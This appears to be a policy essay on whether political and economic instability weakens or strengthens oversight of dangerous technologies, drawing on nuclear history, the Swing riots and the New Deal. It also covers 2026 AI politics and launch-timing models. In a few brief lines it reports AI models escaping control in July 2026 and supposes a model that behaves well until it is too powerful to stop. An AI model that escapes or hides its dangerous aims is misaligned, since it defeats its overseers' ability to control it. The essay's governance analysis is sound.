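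Bunn writes that the known thefts did not happen during political turmoil. Nobody was fighting over the plant in Podolsk when Smirnov stole from it, and Sokov also blames the economic transition rather than the political conflict. This is good evidence that an economic shock can weaken control of a dangerous technology without political turmoil. But Russian wages collapsed partly because the Soviet state collapsed, so the economic and political causes are hard to separate.

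### The biological weapons programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme grew while the government was stable, and political upheaval helped to expose it. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons, then secretly built the largest programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. No foreign inspectors checked for violations, and Soviet newspapers could not investigate. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed the scale of the work. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to end. Russia has never opened its military biology laboratories to foreign inspectors, so outsiders can't tell how fully it complied.

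The collapse also left thousands of people who knew how to make these weapons without a proper income. The *New York Times* reported in 1998 that Iranian representatives had offered some of them jobs. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber later surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria. Scientists with Western research grants were less willing to go. This suggests the grants helped, although the scientists who won them may already have been more attached to the West.

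### What Nunn-Lugar bought

After a failed coup and the disintegration of the Soviet Union raised fears about its nuclear weapons, Congress passed the Nunn-Lugar amendment in November 1991 (Woolf, 2006, *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*). Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar had proposed that the United States pay to secure and destroy Soviet weapons. The programme began with $400 million a year, a little over 0.1% of the American defence budget. For 2013, the government requested about $880 million for this and related work in the former Soviet Union, according to a later edition of the same Congressional Research Service report.

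The money paid for cutting up missiles, bombers and submarines, installing fences and radiation detectors, and demolishing an anthrax factory in Kazakhstan. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency credits the programme with deactivating more than 7,500 nuclear warheads. In a related operation in 1994, American planes flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, enough for about two dozen bombs by the International Atomic Energy Agency's figure. Some of the money was wasted. For example, the United States spent nearly $100 million on a plant to destroy Russian rocket fuel before learning that Russia had already used the fuel in its space programme.

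The number of thefts the programme prevented is harder to estimate. The large seizures stopped after 1995, but American help had improved security at only a few sites by then, so it can't explain most of the change. Would-be thieves may have learned that buyers were scarce, or smugglers may have become better at avoiding the police. The evidence that the programme prevented theft is strongest for the uranium removed from Kazakhstan, since nobody could steal it there afterwards. The programme now works in more than 30 countries, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

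### The generals' revolt in Algeria

France was preparing to test a nuclear device in the Algerian Sahara when four generals seized Algiers on the night of 21 April 1961. They wanted to stop President Charles de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. The test site's main protection was its distance from the coast, about 1,000 miles, since only about a company of soldiers and a platoon of military police guarded it. Automatic machinery in the test tower was needed to assemble the device, so the rebels could not simply have carried off a usable bomb.

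The rebel leader, General Maurice Challe, telephoned General Jean Thiry, who was in charge of the test, and asked him to keep the bomb for the rebels. The army's commander in the Sahara joined the revolt and told units in the region to obey Challe. Thiry seems to have hesitated for about a day. The government in Paris had ordered him to bring the test forward from 1 May. An engineer drove the core of the device to the tower in a small Citroën, while the guarded convoy travelled empty as a decoy. Thiry's team set off the device at dawn on 25 April, about four hours after the generals in Algiers gave up. Sand was blowing across the site, preparations had been hasty, and the explosion produced roughly a tenth of the planned energy.

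Accounts differ on why France blew up a nuclear bomb during the Algiers putsch. In the popular version, the aim was to keep it out of rebel hands. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism expert, talked to former French officials and concluded that this was not the reason. From interviews and memoirs, Tertrais concludes that de Gaulle mainly wanted to show that he was still in charge, though people at the site did worry about losing the device. He found no sign that the rebels had planned to capture it. A later article in Jadaliyya also calls the popular version inflated. Vaïsse's *Algiers Putsch* draws on archives that were closed when he first studied the revolt, and he considers its account of de Gaulle's role one of the new parts.

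If Tertrais is right, the legitimate government took the extra risk, because de Gaulle hurried a nuclear test to prove his authority and the team went ahead in weather that would normally have made them wait. The security of the device also came to depend on Thiry's loyalty, which nobody had planned. A president who feared losing power during the AI transition might similarly order the early use of a powerful AI system.

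### China's Cultural Revolution

Mao Zedong's Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, disrupted China's nuclear programme for years. Nie Rongzhen, a marshal close to Premier Zhou Enlai, ran the programme. An army unit separate from the missile troops stored the warheads. By September 1966, engineers at the main weapons factory, in Qinghai province, had split into rival factions. The next month, the missile troops launched a missile with a live 12-kiloton warhead, which flew over populated areas before exploding in the western desert. Nie later wrote that a premature explosion or a stray missile would have had consequences "too ghastly to contemplate". Mark Stokes, who wrote the chapter on China, says the launch looked unauthorised to some, though according to Chinese accounts Mao approved it.

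In early 1967 a radical group led by Mao's nephew tried to occupy nuclear facilities, but Nie had them intercepted. The regional commander in Xinjiang threatened to seize the nuclear test site unless Mao restrained the Red Guards. In the capital of Qinghai, soldiers killed 169 civilians while retaking a newspaper office. Zhou then declared martial law in the province and put the army in control of the weapons factory. Three months later China tested its first hydrogen bomb, 32 months after its first atomic bomb, which is faster than any other country has made that step. The turmoil made the programme more dangerous but did not slow it down, because the leadership protected the bomb while letting universities and ministries fall apart.

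Afterwards China tightened its control. It moved its central store of warheads to tunnels under a mountain in Shaanxi province, and in 2013 it still kept most of its warheads there, separately from the missiles. Stokes thinks that memories of the Cultural Revolution shaped this system, but China also feared a Soviet attack in 1969, and surveyors had already identified the area as a possible storage site in 1958.

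### Dismissals at the American nuclear agency

In February 2025, as part of a wider cut to the civil service, the Trump administration dismissed about 300 of the roughly 2,000 federal employees of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons. The Energy Department said the number was below 50. The administration reversed all but 28 of the dismissals within days, the Associated Press reported, but managers had trouble reaching people whose email accounts they had already closed. Furloughs during that autumn's government shutdown left fewer than 400 of the agency's employees at work.

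Unrest did not cause the dismissals or the furloughs, and neither is known to have led to an accident or a theft. The contractors who do most of the hands-on work with the weapons stayed in their jobs. Members of Congress and journalists found out about the dismissals at once, whereas in Podolsk nobody noticed the missing uranium for five months. The quick discovery probably helps explain why the administration reversed the dismissals so fast.

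### The United States in the 1970s

American nuclear security was weakest when the country was calm and trusted its government. In the 1950s and most of the 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission set no rules for how private companies should secure bomb-grade material, because it assumed they would protect anything so valuable. According to Bunn, one plant that held enough plutonium for many bombs had one guard during the day and none at night. In the mid-1960s, hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium seem to have disappeared from a plant in Pennsylvania. Bunn thinks senior managers probably stole it for Israel, though he doubts anyone will ever know for sure. If he is right, this one loss was many times larger than all known thefts from the former Soviet Union combined.

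Rules for protecting nuclear sites became much stricter in the 1970s. By 1974, Americans had lived through riots, bombings, the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal, and the share who trusted the government had fallen to about a third. That October, two months after President Nixon resigned, Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave its regulatory role to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. By the end of the decade, nuclear sites had to be able to repel a specified kind of attack, and mock raids tested whether they could.

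Bunn includes public distrust of government and industry among the causes, along with the attack on the 1972 Munich Olympics and India's 1974 nuclear test. Companies that handled nuclear material complained about each new rule, however much protection was already in place, and public distrust made their assurances easier to ignore. Bunn thinks complacency has harmed nuclear security more than turmoil has.

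Other dangerous technologies came under control in the same years. Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union was more stable, but it soon expanded its own programme. The Environmental Protection Agency opened in December 1970, seven months after soldiers shot and killed four students during a protest at Kent State University.

In 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues around the world to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different species, for fear of creating new diseases. About 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975. They agreed to replace the pause with containment that matched each experiment's risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should not go ahead. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules for the research it funded. Private companies could ignore the rules, and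 Congress considered several bills to extend them to companies but passed none. The scientists were worried about their own experiments and would probably have met in a calmer decade too, so Asilomar shows that experts can agree on restraint in a troubled country, but not that the trouble helped.

America's troubles in the 1970s were also much milder than Russia's in the 1990s. Nixon obeyed the Supreme Court when it ordered him to hand over his tapes, Congress kept passing laws, and the government kept paying inspectors. Distrust can lead to stricter rules only if the state can still write them and pay people to enforce them.

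### How far the nuclear record applies to AI

Four countries are too few to show that political crises are safe. If each had faced a 50% chance of an unauthorised nuclear explosion, the chance of seeing none would still be one in sixteen. At 10% each, it would be about two in three. The record makes very high risks unlikely, but it is compatible with a 10% risk, which would be alarming.

The near misses can also be read in opposite ways. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge were careful and disaster was not close. Peter Feaver repeats the political scientist Scott Sagan's comparison to a passenger who survives a flight on which the wing cracks and the engines fail, and who is glad to be alive but does not praise the aircraft. The conduct of the bomber crew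 in Baku and of General Thiry supports Tertrais's view that people behaved responsibly. But in both cases the planned safeguards had already failed, and another officer might have chosen differently.

Stolen AI would also be harder to recover than stolen uranium. The danger from stolen uranium ends when the police get it back, but a thief can copy an AI model without removing the original, and nobody can be sure of finding every copy. The closest nuclear parallel is the theft of weapon designs. A smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan copied three warhead designs, gave one to Libya and turned the other two into computer files that may have gone to other buyers. A buyer with a warhead design still needs uranium or plutonium and a factory, whereas someone with a stolen AI model needs only enough computers to run it.

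Soviet warheads did not become more powerful while the state was falling apart, so Russia and the United States had most of a decade to repair the controls on them. AI developers release more capable models several times a year. If an AI inspectorate lost its staff and took five years to rebuild, the technology it inspected would be very different by then.

Most of the nuclear evidence is about governments guarding their own weapons, whereas private companies build most of the leading AI models. These companies pay their own security staff, so a government could run out of money without leaving the models unguarded. A crash in AI investment would be a closer match to Russia in the 1990s, because the companies might then be unable to pay those staff. The American nuclear industry of the 1960s is probably a better guide to how governments oversee private developers. Oversight of that industry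 was weak because officials trusted the companies.

Finally, Russia had help from the United States, which was rich and stable, understood the technology and was willing to pay. Russia was also willing to let American engineers in. Sokov doubts that the next nuclear state to break down will be as lucky, since several foreign powers may compete for influence there. If the United States were the country in crisis, only China would have comparable expertise in AI, and American officials would be very unlikely to let Chinese engineers into their data centres.

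## How unrest can strengthen oversight instead

Unrest can also lead to stronger oversight. If enough people lose work to AI, promising to control it becomes a way to win elections, and politicians who ignored the subject have to take a position. Fear of disorder can persuade powerful people to accept limits they would normally resist, because they would lose more from riots or a revolution.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used this fear to explain why ruling elites have extended the vote. Protesters threaten a government only while they are on the streets, and they know it may withdraw its concessions once they go home. A right to vote is harder to withdraw than a promise of higher wages, so a frightened elite may have to share power to restore calm. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report evidence for this from Africa and nineteenth-century Europe in *The threat of revolution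 can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. Displaced workers would have a similar reason to demand a law and a permanent AI inspectorate, since a minister's promise to watch the companies might not outlast the protests.

### The Swing riots of 1830

English farm labourers used to earn up to half of their winter income by threshing, or beating the grain out of the harvested crop by hand. Horse-powered threshing machines let each worker thresh about five times as much, and water-powered ones about ten times. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot. They smashed machines, burned haystacks and sent farmers threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing". According to *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020), the unrest spread to 45 counties, involved more than 3,000 incidents and was the largest in English history.

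To find out whether the machines caused the riots, Caprettini and Voth searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, and added machines listed in agricultural surveys. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes where they found a machine and in 13.6% of the others. This comparison could be misleading, because farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, so they also compared parishes by soil. Early machines were profitable only for threshing wheat, which British farmers found hard to grow on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830, although they had not had less unrest in earlier decades.

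By this method, each additional machine led to about 6.5 more riots. That figure is probably too high, because most machines were not advertised. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertised one. If advertisements covered about one machine in nine everywhere, each machine would have led to roughly 0.7 riots. The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes closer to manufacturing towns, where labourers who lost their winter work had a better chance of finding another job.

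The riots came during a dispute over electoral reform. At most 3% of the English population could vote, and most of the large industrial cities had no members of Parliament. The Whigs, who took office in November 1830, wanted to give those cities seats and extend the vote to more property owners, while the Tories opposed any reform. In March 1831 the Whigs' bill passed a vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. The prime minister, Earl Grey, then called an election that was in effect a referendum on the bill.

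Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 of the riots and counted those within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies. Each extra riot raised the reformers' share of a constituency's seats by 0.47 percentage points, after allowing for its earlier results and other local differences. Their average share rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of this rise to the riots, but their estimate that the riots alone would have brought the share to 48.1% implies closer to two-fifths. Their other methods gave effects two to five times as large.

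They also checked whether the areas that rioted had favoured reform all along. Riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which took place before most of the riots. Riots 50 to 75 km away had no clear effect on the 1831 election, so voters seem to have reacted to violence they had seen for themselves.

The House of Lords rejected the bill that autumn, and Grey resigned in May 1832. After riots in the industrial towns, the king promised to appoint enough new lords to pass the bill, and it became law in June. However, a later paper by the same two economists, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), found that rural violence did not influence how members of Parliament voted in March 1831. Peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important role, and violence in towns had some influence.

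The rioters themselves gained very little. The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, although the authorities carried out only 19. The Reform Act roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4% and 6% of the population, but farm labourers still had no vote. In 1833 the reformed Parliament appointed four inspectors to enforce new limits on child labour in textile mills. A year later it made poor relief much harsher, which hurt the same labourers who had rioted. The threshing machine was invented in 1786, but Britain did not give all men the vote until 1918, as Basu, Boix and colleagues note in *Democratizing from Within*.

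Fear of riots may have helped the labourers more than the law did. Caprettini and Voth's earlier working paper, *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in areas where people had rioted. This finding is weak evidence because the published version leaves it out. If it is true, the rioters slowed the spread of the machines without winning any rule against them.

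### The New Deal

American reform in the 1930s came much faster. In November 1932, during the Depression, voters elected Franklin Roosevelt by a landslide. Within a year Congress had insured bank deposits and required companies to disclose their finances before selling new shares to the public. In 1934 it created the Securities and Exchange Commission, which could investigate companies and block a share sale if the disclosures were false. An AI regulator that could demand test results and stop a release would work similarly.

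Scholars disagree about how much unrest contributed to the New Deal. About 1.5 million workers went on strike in 1934, and the next year Congress gave most private-sector workers a legal right to form unions. The political scientist Michael Goldfield argued in 1989 that strikes and radical organisers forced Congress to act. Theda Skocpol and Kenneth Finegold replied that elections and sympathetic politicians mattered more. Fear of disorder explains the financial rules less well, since Congress passed the first of them before the 1934 strikes. Hardship, an election and public anger at bankers seem to have been enough to produce those first rules.

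Congress could also adapt rules that states had already tried. States had been regulating share sales since 1911, and Wisconsin had passed an unemployment insurance law in 1932. By contrast, no country has long experience of regulating frontier AI.

### Whether displaced workers could win a ban

Some philosophers want to use such anger deliberately. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred argue that workers who lose their jobs to AI could win a lasting international ban on research into the most advanced systems. They are responding to three other philosophers who had suggested using AI accidents to build support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that would work, because a company can dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, a very large one may come too late, and a dangerous system might behave well until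 it is too powerful to stop.

Mass unemployment is much harder to dismiss. It would also bring in trade unions and small businesses, which have far more members than AI safety groups do. The unions and businesses would want to freeze AI at a level where it could not take more jobs. Even if they cared nothing about extinction, the freeze would protect people from more dangerous systems.

The argument holds only if the shock is fast. If jobs disappear slowly, governments can buy off each group in turn, and workers may blame themselves for failing to learn new skills. Workers in different countries would also have to act together, which is harder to believe. China allows no independent trade unions, so Chinese workers would have trouble forcing their government to sign a ban. American workers might then hear that a ban at home would hand the industry to China.

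For unrest to strengthen oversight, automation also has to spread before AI becomes dangerous. Sterri and Skjelbred expect this because developers need enormous investments, and investors will want products that make money before they fund the next model. But a developer can earn a great deal from a few uses, such as writing software, while most people keep their jobs. The dangerous behaviour came first in July 2026, when OpenAI's two models escaped before AI had visibly raised national unemployment.

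Anything that reduces the harm to workers also weakens the movement, so Sterri and Skjelbred accept that their strategy might mean opposing income support and other measures that slow automation or limit its damage. They concede that this would be ethically dubious and might fail if the public found out. They also concede that mass unemployment could make AI more dangerous, for example by leaving more skilled people willing to carry out atrocities. An angry labour movement might also stigmatise AI safety research, since it could one day be used to justify lifting the ban.

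### What Americans think about AI

Most Americans already want the government to keep AI under human control. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten called this extremely or very important, and about as many said the same about protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Only about half gave the same importance to technological innovation. In the same poll, 64% said that AI is developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly.

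The share of people who expect AI to reduce job opportunities also rose, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026). But general unease about AI has barely changed. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the same share as in 2023.

These opinions have had little effect on how people vote, because few people give AI priority. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named it as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A politician who ignored AI would lose few of these voters.

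### The 2026 midterms

In November 2026, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. But when a Republican polling firm asked people what had driven their vote, AI came last, at 1% (Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The same people wanted Democrats to crack down on AI companies and data centres, along with health insurers and drug companies. An adviser to several Democratic campaigns said that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI", but felt that the world was changing too fast for them to control.

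Candidates who opposed data centres did well in the 2026 midterms. Democrats with hard-line positions on them won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Groups that spent heavily in favour of AI struggled to win races (Chow, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026). Of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the morning after the election, 13 had strongly pro-AI records (Newsweek, *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms*, 2026). But Republicans in Congress support data centres more than Democrats do, so any heavy Republican losses would have removed many of AI's supporters. Democrats also campaigned on the cost of living, corruption and President Trump.

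Much of the opposition was about electricity. In a Politico poll from early 2026, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21% named job loss, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. Support for a data centre in their area fell from 37% to 12% if it added $50 to their monthly energy bills. The writer Matthew Yglesias argues that the campaigns look like local opposition to any large building project, as Saunders reports in *The Backlash That Hasn’t Arrived...Yet*. If so, a developer could end much of the opposition by paying for its own power, without making its models any safer.

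Unemployment is still well below the level at which Andrew Hall expects a backlash, so the midterms are weak evidence of how voters would react to mass job loss.

### An experiment on political messages

If AI is unpopular, politicians might be able to mobilise people just by talking about it. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested this on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They published their plan for the experiment in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards. Some participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation by an imaginary politician, while a control group read nothing. They then asked everyone whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

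In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how the statements changed these shares.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | down 2.6 points | down 3.0 points |
| Balanced | up 4.0 points | down 3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | up 6.7 points | no significant change |

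The pessimistic statement persuaded more people that the government should act, but did not make them more willing to act themselves. Only about 3% of participants signed a petition on the website, and just over half of those chose the balanced one. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements no longer affected their policy views.

Battiston and colleagues think this partly explains why parties have avoided the subject. Populists do best with issues that split the public into hostile camps, but the statements about AI moved people towards the middle. Reading three paragraphs is very different from losing a job, though, and the experiment took place before most of the layoffs that employers have blamed on AI. It is good evidence that speeches alone will not create a mass movement, but we can't infer from it what several million unemployed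 office workers would do.

### Whether popular rules would make AI safer

Anger about AI could produce a lot of regulation but hardly reduce catastrophic risk. McGuire reports in *The Coming AI Backlash* that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, ranging from simple disclosure requirements to safety tests and bans on new data centres. These bills would affect the most capable models in very different ways.

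| Rule | Effect on frontier AI | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on replacing workers with AI | Slows it a little by reducing developers' income | Small |
| Job protections | Slow the use of AI more than its development | Small, and possibly harmful |
| Local data centre bans | Mostly move construction elsewhere | Very small |
| National ban on new data centres | Slows it if developers can't build abroad | Buys time, but nobody inspects the models |
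| Compulsory safety testing | Delays each model by weeks or months | Large if the tests are good and cover models used inside the company |
| Power to halt training | Stops models that officials judge dangerous | Large if officials find out in time |

Job protections could do harm by changing how developers use their computing power. Anton Leicht told ChinaTalk that 10% unemployment would lead to a pause in the deployment of AI, but not necessarily in its development. People would be upset that AI was everywhere, and a ban on AI agents in offices would address that complaint. Developers could then use their best models internally to build better ones. Suppose a developer uses 60% of its computing power to serve customers and 40% for research. If new rules halved its customers' use of AI, it could move the spare 30% to research, increasing its research computing power by three-quarters. It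 would lose a lot of revenue, so it could do this only while investors were willing to fund it.

The most frightening incidents could happen inside an AI company, where a model might escape or a thief might copy it. Rules on how employers may use AI would not cover either case.

A national ban on new data centres comes closest to serving both workers and safety, because developers need ever more computing power to train larger models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have called for a ban that would last until strong regulations are in place, which would give AI companies a reason to accept safety rules. But existing data centres would keep running, and developers could build new ones abroad. Leicht mentions Australia as a place where they could do so quickly. American officials would then have less control over the computers, though Leicht sees some benefit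 in spreading that control among allies.

Most voters want the government to both protect jobs and prevent catastrophe. Politicians could try to satisfy them just by closing a building site, because that is easier to show on television than a new agency power to inspect unreleased models, which few voters would notice. Safety advocates would have to get their measures into a bill that other people wanted for other reasons.

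The parties may not even agree to regulate. Leicht warns in *AI & Jobs* against counting on job losses to create support for strong AI rules. He expects Democrats to turn against AI, because their voters include many of the young city workers whose jobs it threatens. Republicans could reply that AI is creating manual jobs in data centre construction and eliminating only the office jobs of coastal professionals. AI safety, which worries people in both parties today, might then become a partisan issue, and each change of government could reverse the rules.

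### When unrest is most likely to help

The Swing riots frightened voters, but the army obeyed its orders, Parliament kept sitting and the state could still enforce its laws. The US government was also still working in 1974, when Congress created a nuclear regulator after years of protest and scandal. In Germany after 1930, by contrast, unrest and a divided parliament left the government ruling by decree. Unrest is more likely to strengthen oversight of AI if the legislature can still pass laws and the government can still pay inspectors. But nobody can choose the amount of unrest in advance, so encouraging it is very risky.

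Elections also have to work well enough for angry voters to change who governs. The riots of 1830 mattered partly because an election followed within months and one of the two main parties already wanted reform. American voters have just given Democrats control of Congress, but President Trump, who has resisted slowing AI development, can veto their bills until January 2029. McGuire expects AI to be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. If the critical window opens before then, even a decisive vote for stronger oversight could come too late. The Reform Act passed 22 months after the first riot, and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened almost five years after the 1929 stock market crash.

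Finally, somebody has to have a good proposal ready. The Whigs had wanted to reform Parliament long before the riots, so they could introduce a bill within months of taking office. According to Saunders, Hall makes the same point about AI, arguing that politicians in a panic adopt whatever idea is most readily available. The American government did this in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials. Leicht thinks they overreacted because they had built up so little expertise beforehand. Their testing framework is suited to defending against cyberattacks, because companies with early access to a model can fix their software before criminals can use the model. Early access would do little against a model that could design new pathogens, because nobody could develop and stockpile vaccines against all of them before the model's release.

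## Whether instability favours faster or slower AI development

People who agree that instability raises catastrophic risk can still disagree about how fast AI development should go. Some want developers to slow down so that workers and governments have time to adjust. Others want them to speed up, because governments may function less well later or because advanced AI could protect people from other dangers. Comparing the harms and benefits of waiting with some simple mathematics helps identify which facts the two sides disagree about.

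### A model of when to launch

Even without very capable AI, every year brings some risk of a catastrophe such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and this background risk adds up the longer people wait to deploy such AI. Launch risk is the chance that deploying very capable AI causes a catastrophe, and people take it only once. It should fall over time, as researchers make AI safer and governments learn how to test it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), credits a minimal model of this trade-off to Damon Binder.

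Call the yearly background risk d and the launch risk r, and suppose that r starts at r0 and falls at a rate g. If people wait t years, their chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

e^(−dt) × (1 − r), where r = r0 × e^(−gt)

For people who have survived so far, waiting slightly longer makes the launch safer, which adds gr a year to their chance of survival. It also costs them d(1 − r) a year, because a catastrophe during the wait would destroy a 1 − r chance of a good outcome. They should keep waiting while the gain is larger than the cost. The best date is the one on which the two are equal, when

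r/(1 − r) = d/g

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the launch risk is 20% today and falls at a rate of 20% a year, and that the background risk is 1% a year. The best time to launch is in 7.2 years, when the launch risk has fallen to 4.8%. The chance of survival is then 88.6%, compared with 80% for launching today.

Failing institutions could make launch risk fall more slowly. If inspectors resign, fewer people are left to find flaws in models, and a government that nobody trusts will struggle to negotiate limits with other countries. Researchers inside AI companies would carry on, so the risk would probably keep falling. If g, the rate at which the risk falls, dropped from 20% to 5%, the best wait would be 3.6 years and the chance of survival 80.3%, barely better than launching at once.

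The table gives the results for other invented inputs, with a launch risk of 20% today in every case.

| Yearly background risk | Rate at which launch risk falls | Best wait | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 7.2 years | 88.6% |
| 1% | 5% | 3.6 years | 80.3% |
| 2% | 20% | 3.9 years | 84.0% |
| 2% | 5% | None | 80.0% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 18.5 years | 97.7% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 46 years | 93.6% |

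If unrest also raises the background risk, for example by making war more likely, the case for waiting becomes even weaker. If that risk is 2% a year and institutions are weak, people should launch immediately.

But weak institutions favour an early launch only if the background risk is high. At 0.1% a year, they lengthen the best wait from 18 years to 46, because little else is likely to go wrong in the meantime and even slow progress is worth waiting for. A background risk of 1% a year is very pessimistic, since it would give humanity a 37% chance of surviving a century. Toby Ord's estimate of one in six for all existential risk this century is equivalent to less than 0.2% a year, and it includes the risk from AI. Catastrophes that humanity would recover from are more likely, but they also do less to reduce the chance that a later launch goes well.

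The person who decides when to launch may face a very different risk from everyone else. Suppose that a president has a 20% chance each year of losing power and fears this as much as a catastrophe. For that president d is 20%, so if g is also 20%, the president would launch as soon as r is below 50%, according to the formula. The president would therefore launch today, at a risk of 20%, although everyone else would be better off waiting. Instability can thus cause a premature launch even where safety research is going well.

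The model leaves a lot out. In practice there will be many launches, by developers who don't agree on a date, and a successful launch may not end every other danger.

### Whether a slowdown would protect institutions

Whether instability favours a slowdown depends partly on what causes the instability. Suppose the background risk is 1% a year. If institutions will decay whatever happens to AI, perhaps because of polarisation, launch risk falls at 5% with or without a slowdown, and waiting adds only 0.3 percentage points to the chance of survival. If rapid AI progress would cause the decay, a slowdown could keep launch risk falling at 20%, which would raise the chance of survival from 80.3% to 88.6%.

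Both explanations could be partly right. If a slowdown kept the rate at 10%, the chance of survival would be 84.0%.

So far the American evidence fits the first explanation better. Neither the decline of American democracy in 2025 nor the turmoil at CAISI came from AI job losses, and a slower AI industry would probably not have prevented either. But this evidence comes from years in which AI had displaced few workers, so we can't infer from it how much further institutions would decline after a large shock.

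Rapid progress can also overwhelm healthy institutions. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) expect agreements to weaken and long-range planning to become harder when everything changes quickly. Governments may rush through bad rules, or write good ones that are soon out of date. Bostrom and his coauthors consider the danger greater between countries, where new norms and institutions usually take years or decades to develop. They list both rapid progress and low turbulence as aims, but don't say how much of one to give up for the other.

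In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. He writes that AI models could barely write a coherent line of code four years earlier, and now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. A legislature that takes two years to pass a law will fall further behind if the technology changes faster, even if every member is competent and honest.

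The best launch date also depends on when the decay happens. If everyone could foresee that launch risk would fall at 20% a year for three years and at only 5% afterwards, the best plan would be to launch at the end of the third year, with an 86.4% chance of survival. This is the most persuasive version of the argument for speed, because developers would be using good government while it lasts. But nobody can date a political breakdown that precisely. Developers would also need to have a suitable system ready within three years, and hurrying to build it could raise the launch risk.

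If the crisis is temporary, waiting can be better. If launch risk falls at 5% a year during a five-year crisis and at 20% a year after it, the best plan is to wait about eleven years in total, which gives an 85.4% chance of survival. With these inputs, waiting for recovery is better than launching during the crisis if the crisis lasts less than about 13 years. The median crisis in Peter Turchin's database lasted 22 years, which would be too long to wait out, but a recession or a government shutdown would end much sooner.

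### Bostrom's case for speed

Bostrom counts the background risk differently in his own paper. He considers only people alive now, most of whom will die within a few decades if nothing changes. About 170,000 people die every day. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal.

He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this to about 1,400 years, the figure for someone who always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, an immediate launch increases life expectancy when

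(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends almost entirely on the cure for ageing, because it would give the survivors of even a very dangerous launch so many more years of life.

Bostrom then lets people choose the launch date. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a death rate of 2.5% a year, far higher than most estimates of the yearly risk to humanity. If the launch risk is 20% today and falls at 20% a year, the best wait under his formula is about three years, compared with seven in the earlier example. If the risk falls at only 5% a year, the best choice is to launch at once. If weak institutions slow the fall in risk, they are therefore a reason to launch sooner in his model, even if nothing else threatens humanity.

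He does not recommend rushing all the way to deployment, though. Once developers have a system capable of AGI, safety researchers can study that system instead of its predecessors. He expects very rapid safety progress for a few weeks or months, then fairly rapid progress for about a year. His "swift to harbor, slow to berth" approach is to move quickly towards AGI, then perhaps pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely.

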